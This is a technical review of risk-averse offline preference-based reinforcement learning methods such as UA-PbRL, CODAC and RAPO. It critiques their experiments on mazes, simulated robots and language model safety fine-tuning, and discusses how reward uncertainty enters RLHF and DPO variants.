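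The per-step deduction needs by far the least computation. The CVaR of a sum is never lower than the sum of the CVaRs, so if μₜ and σₜ are right, the adjusted return is a lower bound on CVaR over reward functions, however the errors are correlated. But the deduction is too cautious when a path crosses regions with unrelated errors. For two regions of 50 steps each, with errors independent between regions, the correct penalty is 12.4, but the deduction is 17.5. A single ε for all the steps has the same fault, since it makes every region's reward too high or too low together. Reward functions drawn from an ensemble or from Bayesian REX's posterior can be too high in one region and too low in another.

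### Other ways to train a cautious policy

Offline methods differ in how they keep the policy near its data and in where they apply risk aversion.

| Method | What keeps the policy near the data | Where risk aversion applies | Uncertainty about the reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODAC | lower quantiles for rare actions | remaining return at each step | ignored |
| O-RAAC | imitation of recorded actions | remaining return at each step | ignored |
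| 1R2R | low simulated outcomes where models disagree | each simulated step | ignored |
| UA-PbRL | CODAC's penalty | shortfall below a running threshold | noise in the drawn rewards |

O-RAAC, the algorithm from *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combines a distributional critic with a policy that imitates the recorded actions. Imitation works when the recordings come from one competent policy, but O-RAAC did poorly when Ma and colleagues tested it on the recorded history of an agent that was still learning, which is full of early failures. Nothing kept its critic from overestimating returns, and on one such dataset it predicted an average return of 770,000 when the true figure was 118. CODAC learned to avoid a hazard that the agent behind its data had kept running into, which imitation could hardly have produced. However, Ma and colleagues chose CODAC's settings by running candidate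 policies in the environment, which a strictly offline user could not do.

Rigter and colleagues' 1R2R samples next states pessimistically, which reapplies its risk measure at every simulated step. Such a measure would treat reward noise very differently from static CVaR. Each step would lose 1.755σ, so even noise drawn independently at each step would lower the risk-adjusted return by 17.5 over the 100 steps, as much as a persistent error would. But 1R2R applies its pessimism only to next states and assumes that its rewards are correct. Adding reward uncertainty would give it about the right degree of caution about the reward, but it would still be severe toward ordinary randomness in the environment.

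Another family of methods trains the policy without a reward model. A diffusion policy generates an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps, which lets it represent several distinct ways of doing a task. Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, first train such a policy to reproduce the recorded data and then adjust it directly on the preferences. A regularisation term discourages actions outside the data. Diff-UAPA, the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment for Diffusion Policies*, adds UA-PbRL's Beta prior to this direct training, so the policy itself is the maximum a posteriori fit to the comparisons.

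This avoids the drawn rewards and the critic, along with their cancelling noise, but it also loses the distribution of returns. A prior can stop three lucky wins from moving the policy as much as three hundred would, but a single best fit still provides no tail of returns to average. The method therefore cannot distinguish between two behaviours with the same fitted preference, even if one has a small chance of being very bad.

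## What risk aversion gained and cost in experiments

Several of UA-PbRL's formulas, as printed, should weaken its caution about uncertain rewards. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, its policies still entered risky regions far less often than those of most other methods, and their worst episodes were better. The average return fell in some tasks and rose in others, depending heavily on how each task works.

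### The tasks and their labels

In the first group of tasks, a ball rolls through one of three mazes with the same layouts as the Gridworld maps. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 disturbs every movement inside a marked region. As in Gridworld, Xu and colleagues recorded a risky policy and a safe one, this time with 30 trajectories from each, and a program labeled the risky segment as preferred 60% of the time. The dataset has 2,000 comparisons of 100-step segments.

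The second group uses simulated robots. In Risky Ant, a four-legged robot walks from the point (2, 2) to (8, 8), and a noisy disc of radius 2 lies across the straight line between them. Risky Swimmer has a similar layout with a smaller disc. The reward at each step is a tenth of the robot's velocity minus its distance to the goal, so returns are negative and slow trips score lower. The reward includes no penalty for entering the disc.

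Each robot's dataset contains 100 trajectories from an agent that maximised expected return, 100 from one that maximised CVaR, and 5,000 comparisons of 100-step segments. If the true rewards of two segments differed by more than 10, the program labelled the one with the higher reward as preferred. Otherwise it chose the segment with more steps inside the disc. A gap of 10 over 100 steps is an average difference of 0.1 in distance to the goal, so the second rule applies only to near-ties.

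The third group uses real human comparisons from the public Uni-RLHF platform for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, two simulated runners from the D4RL benchmark. Xu and colleagues added random penalties in the style of *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*. HalfCheetah has a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step above a speed limit, and Walker2d has a 10% chance of losing 30 points at each step where it leans too far.

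Every method ran for 100 test episodes after its last training epoch, and the whole experiment used four random seeds. The tail return is CVaR at α = 0.1, which here is the average return of the worst ten episodes. With four seeds, the standard error of an average is half the standard deviation printed after the ± sign.

Ordinary preference-based RL fits one reward function by maximum likelihood and trains the policy with conservative Q-learning. Two other baselines use five reward models, one with a risk-neutral policy and one with CODAC's risk-averse objective. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a reward model.

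### Clear gains in one maze, uncertain gains in the others

| Maze | Measure | Ordinary | Risk-averse ensemble | UA-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tail return | −60.0 ± 0.0 | −60.0 ± 0.0 | −16.6 ± 58.9 |
| 1 | steps in risky region | 272.7 ± 20.2 | 172.3 ± 19.7 | 86.1 ± 86.4 |
| 2 | tail return | 42.3 ± 16.7 | 48.3 ± 8.0 | 53.1 ± 10.5 |
| 2 | steps in risky region | 121.2 ± 5.9 | 98.0 ± 16.1 | 5.2 ± 7.3 |
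| 3 | tail return | 22.7 ± 51.7 | 19.2 ± 68.5 | 48.9 ± 55.1 |
| 3 | steps in risky region | 71.1 ± 71.7 | 53.7 ± 47.0 | 27.7 ± 33.1 |

UA-PbRL has the best average in every row, but the evidence is strong only for violations, and mainly in the second maze. There it spent 93 fewer steps in the region than the risk-averse ensemble, with a standard error of about 9. The difference was 86 in the first maze, with a standard error of 44, and 26 in the third, with a standard error of 29. The gain in tail return over ordinary preference-based RL is less than two standard errors in all three mazes.

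A tail return of exactly −60 for every seed probably means that the worst episodes used all 600 steps, at −0.1 per step, without reaching the goal. UA-PbRL's average of −16.6 in the first maze has such a wide spread that at least one of its seeds probably scored near −60 too. In the second maze, the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 50.8 steps in the region. These episodes account for almost all of its overall average of 5.2 steps per episode, so the typical episode avoided the region completely.

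Risk aversion did not clearly lower mean return in the mazes. UA-PbRL had the highest mean in the third maze (70.3) and was within 0.4 of the highest in the second. In the first, CPL averaged 47.6 to UA-PbRL's 32.6, but CPL spent 310.5 steps per episode in the risky region, the most of any method.

### What each part of the method contributed

In the robot tasks, Xu and colleagues also tested versions of UA-PbRL that each lacked one part. One version used a flat prior instead of the learned Beta prior, and another trained the policy on expected return instead of CVaR.

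| Method | Ant: mean | Ant: tail | Ant: violations | Swimmer: mean | Swimmer: tail | Swimmer: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58 | −2,822 | −4,513 | 333 |
| Risk-averse ensemble | −1,677 | −2,592 | 51 | −2,791 | −3,792 | 220 |
| UA-PbRL, risk-neutral | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53 | −2,575 | −4,070 | 231 |
| UA-PbRL, flat prior | −2,061 | −2,577 | 44 | −2,711 | −3,856 | 252 |
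| UA-PbRL | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 | −2,913 | −3,498 | 114 |

Removing either part at least doubles the violations in both tasks. In Risky Ant, neither reduced version does much better than the ensemble on violations or tail return, so most of the gain depends on having both parts. The loss in mean return is clearest in Risky Swimmer, where UA-PbRL has the best tail return and the lowest mean of the seven methods Xu and colleagues compared. CPL has the highest mean there, −2,498, but its tail return is 483 points worse than UA-PbRL's.

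The learned prior does better than one would expect, given that it counts the same votes twice. A likely reason is that exact segments rarely recur in these tasks. If a segment can start at any step, 200 Ant recordings of up to 400 steps contain as many as 60,000 different segments, while 5,000 comparisons can include at most 10,000. Most segments that appear at all therefore appear only once. With a flat prior, a segment compared once, against an average opponent, gets a target of log 2 if it won and −log 2 if it lost. The Beta network can instead use the results of similar segments, which may help more than the double counting hurts.

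The risk-neutral version also had fewer violations in Risky Swimmer than ordinary preference-based RL (231 against 333), probably because the new reward procedure changed the mean rewards. A wider spread of rewards on the risky path cannot be the cause, since a risk-neutral policy ignores spread. The distributional critic is also an unlikely cause, because D-PbRL, a baseline that trains the policy with CODAC but keeps the ordinary reward model, had 317 violations.

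The paper doesn't say whether D-PbRL maximised the mean or the tail, but its results suggest the mean, since in Risky Ant it had the highest mean return and the most violations. If so, no version combined a single reward function with a risk-averse policy. Testing one would show how much of UA-PbRL's caution is a response to noisy movement rather than to doubt about the reward.

The ensemble is an imperfect substitute for that run. Xu and colleagues don't explain how the five models' disagreement enters the risk-averse objective. If the policy trained on the average of the five rewards, the disagreement had no effect. The ensemble also uses CODAC's objective, while UA-PbRL uses Lim and Malik's running threshold, so the two methods differ in more than their reward models.

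### The price of caution in Risky Ant

Xu and colleagues trained UA-PbRL at four risk levels (α) in Risky Ant. The tail column uses the worst tenth of episodes in every row, regardless of the α used in training.

| α in training | Mean return | Tail return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1,768 ± 44 | −2,635 ± 104 | 53.2 ± 6.6 |
| 0.2 | −1,993 ± 73 | −2,539 ± 102 | 30.1 ± 4.9 |
| 0.1 | −1,896 ± 70 | −2,215 ± 99 | 21.8 ± 3.9 |
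| 0.05 | −2,084 ± 89 | −2,420 ± 112 | 19.1 ± 2.8 |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 reduces the mean by 128, or 7%, raises the tail by 420, and cuts violations by 59%. On BROIL's blend of mean and CVaR, the policy at α = 0.1 scores higher than the risk-neutral one unless the mean has a weight above 0.77.

Risk aversion lowers reward only slightly here, partly because the shortest path around the disc is only 11% longer than the straight line. A robot that took this path at constant speed would accumulate about 17% more distance penalty, and UA-PbRL still crosses the disc in some episodes. The same caution would lower reward more if the hazard required a longer detour.

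The other two rows do not fit a smooth trade-off. At α = 0.2, both the mean and the tail are worse than at α = 0.1. Measured by true returns, the α = 0.2 policy did worse than the α = 0.1 policy even on its own objective, the average over the worst fifth of episodes. Outside its worst tenth, its mean return is −1,933. Its second-worst tenth can be no better than that, so its worst fifth averages at most −2,236. The α = 0.1 policy's worst fifth averages at least −2,215, which is the average of its worst tenth.

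At α = 0.05, the mean and the tail are again both worse than at 0.1. The policy trained at 0.05 may still do better in the worst 5% of episodes, which the paper doesn't report. Its target is harder to estimate, since only two of the critic's 32 quantiles lie below 0.05 if they are evenly spaced. The gaps between α = 0.1 and its neighbours are about two to five standard errors, so chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain all of them.

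In this task, lowering α steadily reduces how much the robot enters the disc, but its effect on returns is irregular. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar irregularity with known rewards. On its medium-quality HalfCheetah data, training at α = 0.25 gave a CVaR of 252, measured at α = 0.1, while training at α = 0.1 gave 214. On the equivalent Walker2d data, training at α = 0.1 gave a much higher CVaR than training at α = 0.25, 751 against 497.

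### When the cautious policy also has the higher average

On one Walker2d dataset with human labels, UA-PbRL improved both mean and tail return over ordinary preference-based RL. The dataset, medium-replay, is the stored experience of a partly trained agent. Mean return was 679 with UA-PbRL and 449 with the ordinary method, and tail return was 659 and 223. The walker never leaned past the limit under UA-PbRL, but did so for 46 steps per episode under the ordinary policy.

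No policy can have a higher mean return than the one that maximises it. When a risk-averse policy has a higher mean return than a risk-neutral one, the risk-neutral learner must have failed to maximise the mean, because its reward was wrong, its data were too sparse or its training went badly.

The average penalty for a violating step is 7 points in HalfCheetah and 3 in Walker2d. Multiplying this by the reduction in violations gives the part of UA-PbRL's extra mean return that came from avoiding penalties. The rest must come from the task's original reward.

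| Dataset | Violations, ordinary | Violations, UA-PbRL | Penalty avoided | Change in mean return | Change in original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d medium-replay | 46.3 | 0.0 | 139 | +230 | +91 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 55.5 | 13.3 | 127 | +726 | +600 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 83.4 | 17.1 | 464 | +353 | −111 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 105.5 | 49.0 | 396 | −2 | −398 |

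In HalfCheetah, UA-PbRL's caution reduced the original reward it earned on both datasets, presumably because it ran more slowly. On medium-replay, the penalties it avoided were about four times as large as the reward it lost. On medium-expert, the two amounts were almost equal. If the penalty were half as large, UA-PbRL would have had the lower mean on medium-expert, by about 200 points.

Walker2d is different because leaning too far also leads to falling, which ends the episode. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that its risk-averse agents had higher mean returns partly because their episodes lasted longer, which gave them more steps to collect reward. On the medium-expert data, most of UA-PbRL's advantage came from walking better or for longer, and avoided penalties explain only about a sixth of it. The risk-averse ensemble had slightly fewer violations than UA-PbRL on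 that dataset (12.4 against 13.3) but a lower mean return (919 against 1,153).

The tail improves along with the mean because violating steps harm both. With n violating steps, HalfCheetah's total penalty averages 7n and has a standard deviation of 21√n. Chance alone therefore gives a standard deviation of about 190 at 83 violating steps and about 87 at 17. Avoiding a hazard can improve both the mean and the tail when the hazard is common enough to reduce the mean noticeably. A hazard that occurs once in ten thousand episodes would hardly affect the mean, and avoiding it would usually lower average return noticeably.

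Ordinary preference-based RL had little chance to learn about these penalties. The human labels are for the original tasks, which have no random penalties, so the labellers probably never saw one. Ma and colleagues trained a risk-neutral CODAC on true rewards that included the penalties, and it reached a mean of 348 on the corresponding HalfCheetah data. D-PbRL, which also uses CODAC but learns its reward from the labels, reached 66. The two papers' set-ups may differ in detail, but the gap suggests that much of the ordinary learner's poor result came from optimising a reward that left out the penalties.

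UA-PbRL's labels also left out the hazard, so it is less obvious why the method avoided it. Xu and colleagues reply that high speeds and large angles are rare in the data, so the rewards learned for them are uncertain. This is plausible for the medium-replay sets, which contain a lot of clumsy early behaviour, but doubtful for HalfCheetah medium-expert, where the speed limit is 6. In *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, most of the expert HalfCheetah data exceeded a limit of 10, so fast running should be common in any mixture that includes expert runs.

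Human labels add another complication because comparisons are scarce and people disagree with one another. The 2024 workshop version emphasised this disagreement. Xu and colleagues did not test the flat prior or the risk-neutral objective on these four datasets.

CPL's results varied most from task to task. On HalfCheetah medium-expert its mean was 530, close to the other methods' means. On Walker2d medium-expert its mean was 32 and its tail was −967, with 465 violating steps per episode in the worst tenth. Its high means in the first maze and in Risky Swimmer are therefore poor evidence that it would be safe elsewhere.

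Risk aversion can also lower both the mean and the tail. On medium-quality Walker2d data with true rewards, the risk-averse CODAC of Ma and colleagues had a mean of 1,121 and a tail of 902, against 1,537 and 1,159 for the risk-neutral version. They suggest that CVaR estimates vary more than estimates of the mean, which makes training unstable. On Walker2d replay data, the risk-averse version was better on both, with 450 and 261 against 359 and 106. They also think the mean and the tail are highly correlated on these datasets, which would explain why their risk-neutral version often had a good tail too.

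### Three hazards in the same place

The experiments are meant to test caution about rewards estimated from few comparisons. But in the mazes and the robot tasks, the region with noisy movement also has few comparisons per trajectory and is where the researchers count violations. A policy that avoided noisy movement but ignored reward uncertainty would therefore score well on all of these tests.

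Ma and colleagues gave CODAC the true rewards in a similar Ant task, where crossing a region occasionally triggered a large penalty. Making CODAC risk-averse cut violations over 100 episodes by 63%, from 936 to 348. The mean return fell from −433 to −456, while the tail return rose from −847 to −687. In UA-PbRL, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 cut violations by 59%. The tasks differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but CODAC's result shows that risk aversion can cut violations this much even when the reward is known.

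The comparison between the flat and learned priors is the best evidence that the reward model also matters. The noise and policy objective are the same in both cases, and the learned prior still halves the violations. However, the prior changes the mean rewards as well as their spread, so even this result does not establish that the policy was avoiding uncertainty.

A cleaner test would separate uncertainty about the reward from unpredictable movement. A designer could remove most of the comparisons for the quiet route and keep plenty for the noisy one. Caution about the reward would then favour the noisy route, while caution about movement would still favour the quiet one. Another version would keep movement predictable everywhere and vary only the number of comparisons.

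The tasks are also easier because half of the trajectories in the mazes and robot tasks come from a policy that already avoids the risky region or maximises CVaR. UA-PbRL only has to identify which behaviour in the data to follow. Ma and colleagues tested CODAC on a harder problem, where all the trajectories came from a risk-neutral agent. In a simpler version of the Ant task, with a point in place of the robot, CODAC still avoided the risky region in every test episode. Nobody has reported whether UA-PbRL can also learn to avoid risk from risk-neutral data when the rewards are learned.

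### Overriding the labels

Xu and colleagues deliberately made the synthetic labels favour risk, to test whether a method would stay cautious anyway. As in Gridworld, the comparisons leave hardly any doubt about which route the labels favour overall. About half of the 2,000 maze comparisons should pair a risky segment with a safe one, and a 60% win rate over 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of only about 1.5 percentage points.

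UA-PbRL therefore departs from a preference that is quite clear in the data. Whether that is good depends on what the labels represent. If they are a rough guide to the true return, the departure did no visible harm in the second and third mazes, where UA-PbRL's mean was as high as any other method's. If they record what people want, a person who knowingly prefers the faster route gets the slower one. The violation count doesn't distinguish these cases, because every step in the region counts as a violation, including steps that were rewarded under the labels.

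In Risky Ant and Risky Swimmer the conflict is milder, since the labels favour the disc only in near-ties. The human-label tasks have no built-in preference for risk, and UA-PbRL's gains there are large compared with the differences between seeds. These gains are the paper's strongest results, though the cause of the caution is uncertain.

A brief search of papers since January 2025 found no independent replication of these results. The closest later work, *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment for Diffusion Policies*, proposes a new method. Xu and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could rerun the experiments with more seeds and add the missing comparison between risk-averse policies trained with a single reward function and those trained with a distribution over reward functions.

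## Applying risk aversion to language models

When a language model writes, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The result of each action is certain, whereas in the robot tests noisy ground could push the robot off course. For a single prompt, all the randomness comes from the model's own sampling, and a designer can reduce it directly by making the model pick likely tokens more often. The uncertainty that calls for a special method is therefore mostly about the reward.

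The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes new responses during training, but the reward model that scores them was trained on comparisons people made beforehand. Lou and colleagues therefore class RLHF as offline. They also class methods that collect new labels between rounds as offline within each round.

A language model normally receives one reward, for the finished response, which removes two difficulties that UA-PbRL has with robots. If the reward model draws one score per response, reward errors cannot cancel out across steps. The running threshold also stays fixed while the model writes, because no reward arrives to change it, so the policy doesn't need the threshold as an extra input.

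But the constant that comparisons can't determine causes more trouble with language models. People compare two responses to the same prompt and never responses to different prompts, so every prompt has its own constant. Suppose two responses to a cooking question have rewards of 1 and 3, and two responses to a legal question have rewards of −5 and −3. Adding 10 to both legal rewards doesn't change any predicted human preference, but it moves the legal question from the bottom of the reward distribution to the top. A tail pooled over all prompts would therefore depend on these constants. The tail has a clear meaning only within one prompt, or when rewards are measured against a reference response, as in BROIL's relative version.

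Constants that shift the scores of all responses to a prompt equally account for much of the disagreement between real reward models. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models that shared everything except their final layer, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20. On reasoning prompts, the variance of the ten scores for the preferred response averaged 4.71, but the variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses averaged only 0.09, so the models nearly agreed on which response was better and by how much. On chat prompts the figures were 4.22 and 2.37, so more of the disagreement was about how the two responses compared.

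### The caution already built in

RLHF has a safeguard that most robot methods lack. Training starts from a reference model that already writes sensible text, and a penalty discourages departures from it. If π(y|x) is the probability that the new model gives response y to prompt x, the adjusted reward is

r(x, y) − η · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The average of the log term over the new model's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. The best policy under this reward multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/η) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

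At η = 1, overestimating a response's reward by 3 multiplies its odds by about 20. This raises the probability of a response that the reference model writes 5% of the time to 51%, while a response that it writes once in a million attempts stays very rare. The penalty therefore protects well against strange text but does little when ordinary-looking text has a wrong score.

Banerjee and colleagues give two reasons for keeping a policy near the reference model. The gap between the learned reward and the true one grows as the policy moves away, and large departures can destroy abilities that the reward model doesn't measure. But the penalty for moving away is the same whether a reward is based on a thousand similar comparisons or on one, a difference that risk-averse methods try to take into account.

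### UA-PbRL's test on harmful prompts

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two public models, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3-8B. They selected 10,000 comparisons from a larger safety dataset, with more safe responses than harmful ones, and prioritized safety over helpfulness in the labels. The critic used 128 quantiles and a risk level of α = 0.1. To test the models, they used 280 prompts from 14 categories of harm and had GPT-4o compare each trained model's responses with those of its starting model, again prioritizing safety.

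The paper's argument for risk aversion is that harmful sentences are rare in the data, so their rewards are uncertain and a risk-averse policy avoids them. The vote counts alone don't support this. Suppose each response appears in one comparison. The belief about a safe response that wins is Beta(2, 1), and the belief about the harmful response that loses to it is Beta(1, 2). Their mean log-odds are 1 and −1, but the two beliefs are equally wide. Ordinary training would already favour the safe response, and risk aversion would add nothing. The argument holds only if the network treats harmful responses as a rarer kind of text, with fewer similar examples to learn from.

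The table shows how often each trained model beat its starting model. The win counts are calculated from the six percentages, each of which corresponds to a whole number of wins out of 280.

| Method | TinyLlama-1.1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 53.2% (149 wins) | 59.3% (166 wins) |
| Distributional Preference Learning | 60.7% (170 wins) | 62.9% (176 wins) |
| UA-PbRL | 61.1% (171 wins) | 65.7% (184 wins) |

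UA-PbRL leads Distributional Preference Learning, a rival method that uses a different kind of reward distribution, by one prompt out of 280 on the smaller model and eight on the larger. Each win rate has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so the test does not show which method is better.

The risk-averse method's win rate is 7.9 points higher than ordinary RLHF's on the smaller model and 6.4 points higher on the larger. These differences are 1.9 and 1.6 standard errors if the win rates are treated as independent. All the methods faced the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison would probably be more precise. The method likely improves on ordinary RLHF, but that baseline was weak. On TinyLlama, ordinary RLHF was only about one standard error better than no training.

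Win rate is also a poor measure of the tail that UA-PbRL is meant to improve, because it counts a response slightly less safe than the starting model's the same as a complete set of instructions for a crime. Sampling a hundred responses to each prompt and grading the worst ones would be a more direct test.

Both models are small and date from 2024. The later methods described below were also tested only on small models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how risk aversion would affect a current frontier model.

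### When the spread is disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell introduced Distributional Preference Learning (DPL) in 2024. Like UA-PbRL, it learns a distribution of rewards for each response, but in DPL the spread represents hidden context, meaning facts that influenced a person's judgement but are missing from the reward model's input. For example, one labeller may have judged helpfulness and another safety, and the dataset may record only which response each preferred.

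A blunt critique of a poem might have a reward of 3 for 80% of readers and −4 for the other 20%, while a gentler critique has a reward of 1 for everyone. The blunt critique has a higher mean reward (1.6 versus 1) but a lower CVaR at α = 0.2 (−4 versus 1), so a risk-averse model writes the gentler one. More labels would not change this choice because the spread comes from differences among readers, though they could if it came from scarce data.

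Risk aversion over disagreement therefore protects a minority from responses they strongly dislike, but gives the majority responses they like less. The risk level α sets how small that minority can be. At α = 0.05, strong dislike from one reader in twenty is enough to determine the choice of response. This may be right for dangerous requests, where people judging helpfulness and people judging safety give very different scores. It's a poor way to settle matters of taste, where the model would do better to ask what the reader wants.

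Lou and colleagues measure disagreement between people separately from lack of knowledge, but recommend filtering out responses that score high on either. This is sensible for lack of knowledge, but filtering out disagreement also removes every topic on which people really differ.

In the safety test, all the labels followed one rule, safety first. Xu and colleagues suggest that this gave DPL little hidden context to find, but DPL still matched UA-PbRL on the smaller model. Like UA-PbRL, their version of DPL learned a mean and a variance and used a risk-averse policy step. Ordinary RLHF had neither a reward distribution nor a risk-averse step. The gain over RLHF might therefore come from the risk-averse step, and almost any learned spread of rewards might be enough for it to work. Xu and colleagues did not repeat the ablations from their robot tests, which could have checked this.

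### Moving less where the reward is uncertain

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, build the uncertainty into the penalty for leaving the reference model. The adjusted reward for a response becomes

r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where σ² is the variance of the reward estimate. Departures are cheap for well-supported responses and expensive for doubtful ones.

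Banerjee and colleagues treat the reward model as one random draw from all those that training could have produced, which makes the trained policy random too. They define risk as the probability that this policy has a lower true average reward than the reference model, so the tail consists of bad policies rather than bad individual responses. This probability measures how often training lowers the true average reward, but not by how much. In a toy problem with three possible responses, ordinary training ended below the reference for 39% of simulated reward estimates, compared with 0.15% for the variance-aware version.

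The 2024 paper works out which small update has the lowest risk. If errors in different responses' rewards are independent, the probability of each response should change in proportion to

S(y) = (R(y) − c) / σ²(y)

where R(y) is the estimated reward and c is the average estimate for that prompt, weighted by 1/σ². Take three responses with estimates of 4, 2 and 1 and variances of 9, 1 and 1. The weighted average is 1.63, so the values of S are 0.26, 0.37 and −0.63. The second response gains the most probability, although the first has twice its estimated reward. An unweighted update would subtract the plain average, 2.33, and so raise only the first response.

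Subtracting c matters because preference comparisons leave a constant in each prompt's rewards undetermined. The 2025 paper gives a solution that multiplies the reference probability by exp(R/(βσ²)), without subtracting anything from R. If two responses to the same prompt both have R = 2 and their variances are 1 and 4, this formula with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the more certain response by 4.5. Subtracting 4 from both rewards would not affect any comparison, but the formula would then favour the less certain response by the same factor. The paper's training algorithm uses the adjusted reward, not this formula.

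The theory implies that strengthening the ordinary KL penalty limits how much an update can lower the true reward, but doesn't make it less likely that the update will lower it. This holds for updates small enough that no response's probability reaches zero. A stronger penalty shortens the step, but a step in a bad direction lowers the true reward whether it is long or short.

A risk-neutral statistician would also do something close to dividing by the variance, σ². If the true rewards of different responses have variance τ², the statistician would get the best guess for each reward by shrinking its estimate's distance from the average by the factor τ²/(τ² + σ²). When σ² is much larger than τ², this factor is nearly proportional to 1/σ². Much of the benefit may therefore come from better estimates rather than from risk aversion.

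### What the variance-aware experiments found

In the 2025 experiments, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 ordinary and 80 variance-aware policies for each combination of language model and reward model. For GPT-2 with ten reward models, a separate, larger model supplied the true reward. In that setting, 29% of the ordinary policies ended below the reference, compared with 5% of the variance-aware policies. The mean reward did not differ significantly (0.31 for ordinary, 0.34 for variance-aware).

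In the experiments with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, other language models rated the beauty of a text as a range between 1 and 100. The training reward was a random number from that range, and the "true" reward was its midpoint. The reward estimates were therefore correct on average by construction and had a known variance, neither of which is guaranteed with real reward models. The changes in score were also tiny. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the scorer, variance-aware training cut Mistral's risk from 36% to 7%, but the average scores were 33.06 with it and 33.09 without. If scores were roughly normal across policies, these figures imply an average gain over the reference of about 0.2 points out of 100.

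Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), the method in the 2024 paper, replaces the reward with the score S and keeps the usual KL penalty. In a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues trained twenty reward models, again differing only in the final layer, on about 9,200 human comparisons. The models' rankings of held-out pairs matched human choices only 58.6% of the time on average. Each training run used one of the twenty as its reward and the other nineteen to estimate the variance, while a separate reward model scored the results. The table gives the share of runs that ended no better than the reference, at three limits on the KL divergence.

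| Model | Training objective | Limit 0.5 | Limit 2 | Limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | estimated reward | 15.5% | 20.2% | 37.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | reward − 0.1 × variance | 15.7% | 20.3% | 37.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | RAPO | 14.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | estimated reward | 27.7% | 47.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | reward − 0.1 × variance | 26.7% | 46.2% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RAPO | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

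Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the reward, which is closely related to using CVaR when rewards are normally distributed, made almost no difference. A heavier penalty can do harm. In simulations with 100 possible responses and randomly assigned variances, subtracting the full variance raised the risk from 19% to 33%, while the theoretically best update lowered it to 7%. Uncertain responses were no worse than others in those simulations, so the penalty only added errors to the rewards. It would be more useful where uncertain responses tend to be bad.

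The Qwen result looks impressive but calls for caution. The paper's text reports 20 runs per figure, while its table reports 60 to 69. The gap at the widest limit is convincing with either number, but the gap at the tightest limit is doubtful with 20. The Qwen gain is also much larger than the gain in a test where Banerjee and colleagues could solve for the best update exactly, using 16 candidate responses for each of 512 prompts. In that test, the risk fell from 29% to 24% when the reference gave every candidate the same probability. Policies trained under the same limit may also have ended at different distances from the reference.

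Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly cover these runs. Some responses are so improbable under a real language model that no usable step is small enough for the theorem to apply. Training also sampled only one response per prompt, so RAPO subtracted an average over the whole batch instead of a separate average for each prompt.

RAPO calculates the variance from raw scores, so a prompt on which the reward models differ only by a constant looks uncertain even if they agree exactly about which response is better. Subtracting each model's score for a reference response before calculating the variance would remove this false uncertainty. The number of reward models also matters. With five instead of twenty, RAPO's risk on Qwen rose to between 14% and 22%, still well below the risk with ordinary training. In a simulation with only three, the variance estimates were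 so noisy that using them was worse than ignoring uncertainty.

### Tails of drift and tails of harm

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats a multiple of log(π/π_ref) as the reward of a response and adjusts the model so that these rewards predict the recorded preferences. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a risk measure to DPO to form Ra-DPO.

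Ra-DPO's random variable is the policy's drift from the reference model at a single token. At each position, Ra-DPO calculates log(π_ref/π) for each token the reference model might write next. The average of these values under the reference model is the KL divergence at that position, which an earlier method, TDPO, penalised. Ra-DPO replaces the average with CVaR or a similar risk measure and sums the results over the response. In its more successful version, training reduces this drift along the responses that people rejected.

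Suppose the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and training changes them to 0.99 and 0.01. The log ratios are −0.10 and 2.30, with an average of 0.14 under the reference model. A measure of the highest tenth gives 2.30, which strongly reflects the drop in the second token's probability, while a measure of the lowest tenth gives −0.10 and barely reflects it. Zhang and colleagues describe their risk measures as concave in one place and convex in another, which would mean measuring opposite tails.

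In tests with GPT-2 Large and two Pythia models, Ra-DPO generally stayed closer to the reference model than TDPO while predicting preferences about as well or better. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, its best version won 55.7% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 52.2% for the corresponding version of TDPO and 44.7% for DPO. The paper names two different opponents for these comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo and an older 12-billion-parameter Pythia assistant, and the second is far more plausible because the trained models were so small.

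None of this addresses uncertainty about the reward. A preference based on three careless labels affects Ra-DPO and DPO equally. Low drift also doesn't prevent harm if the reference model is harmful.

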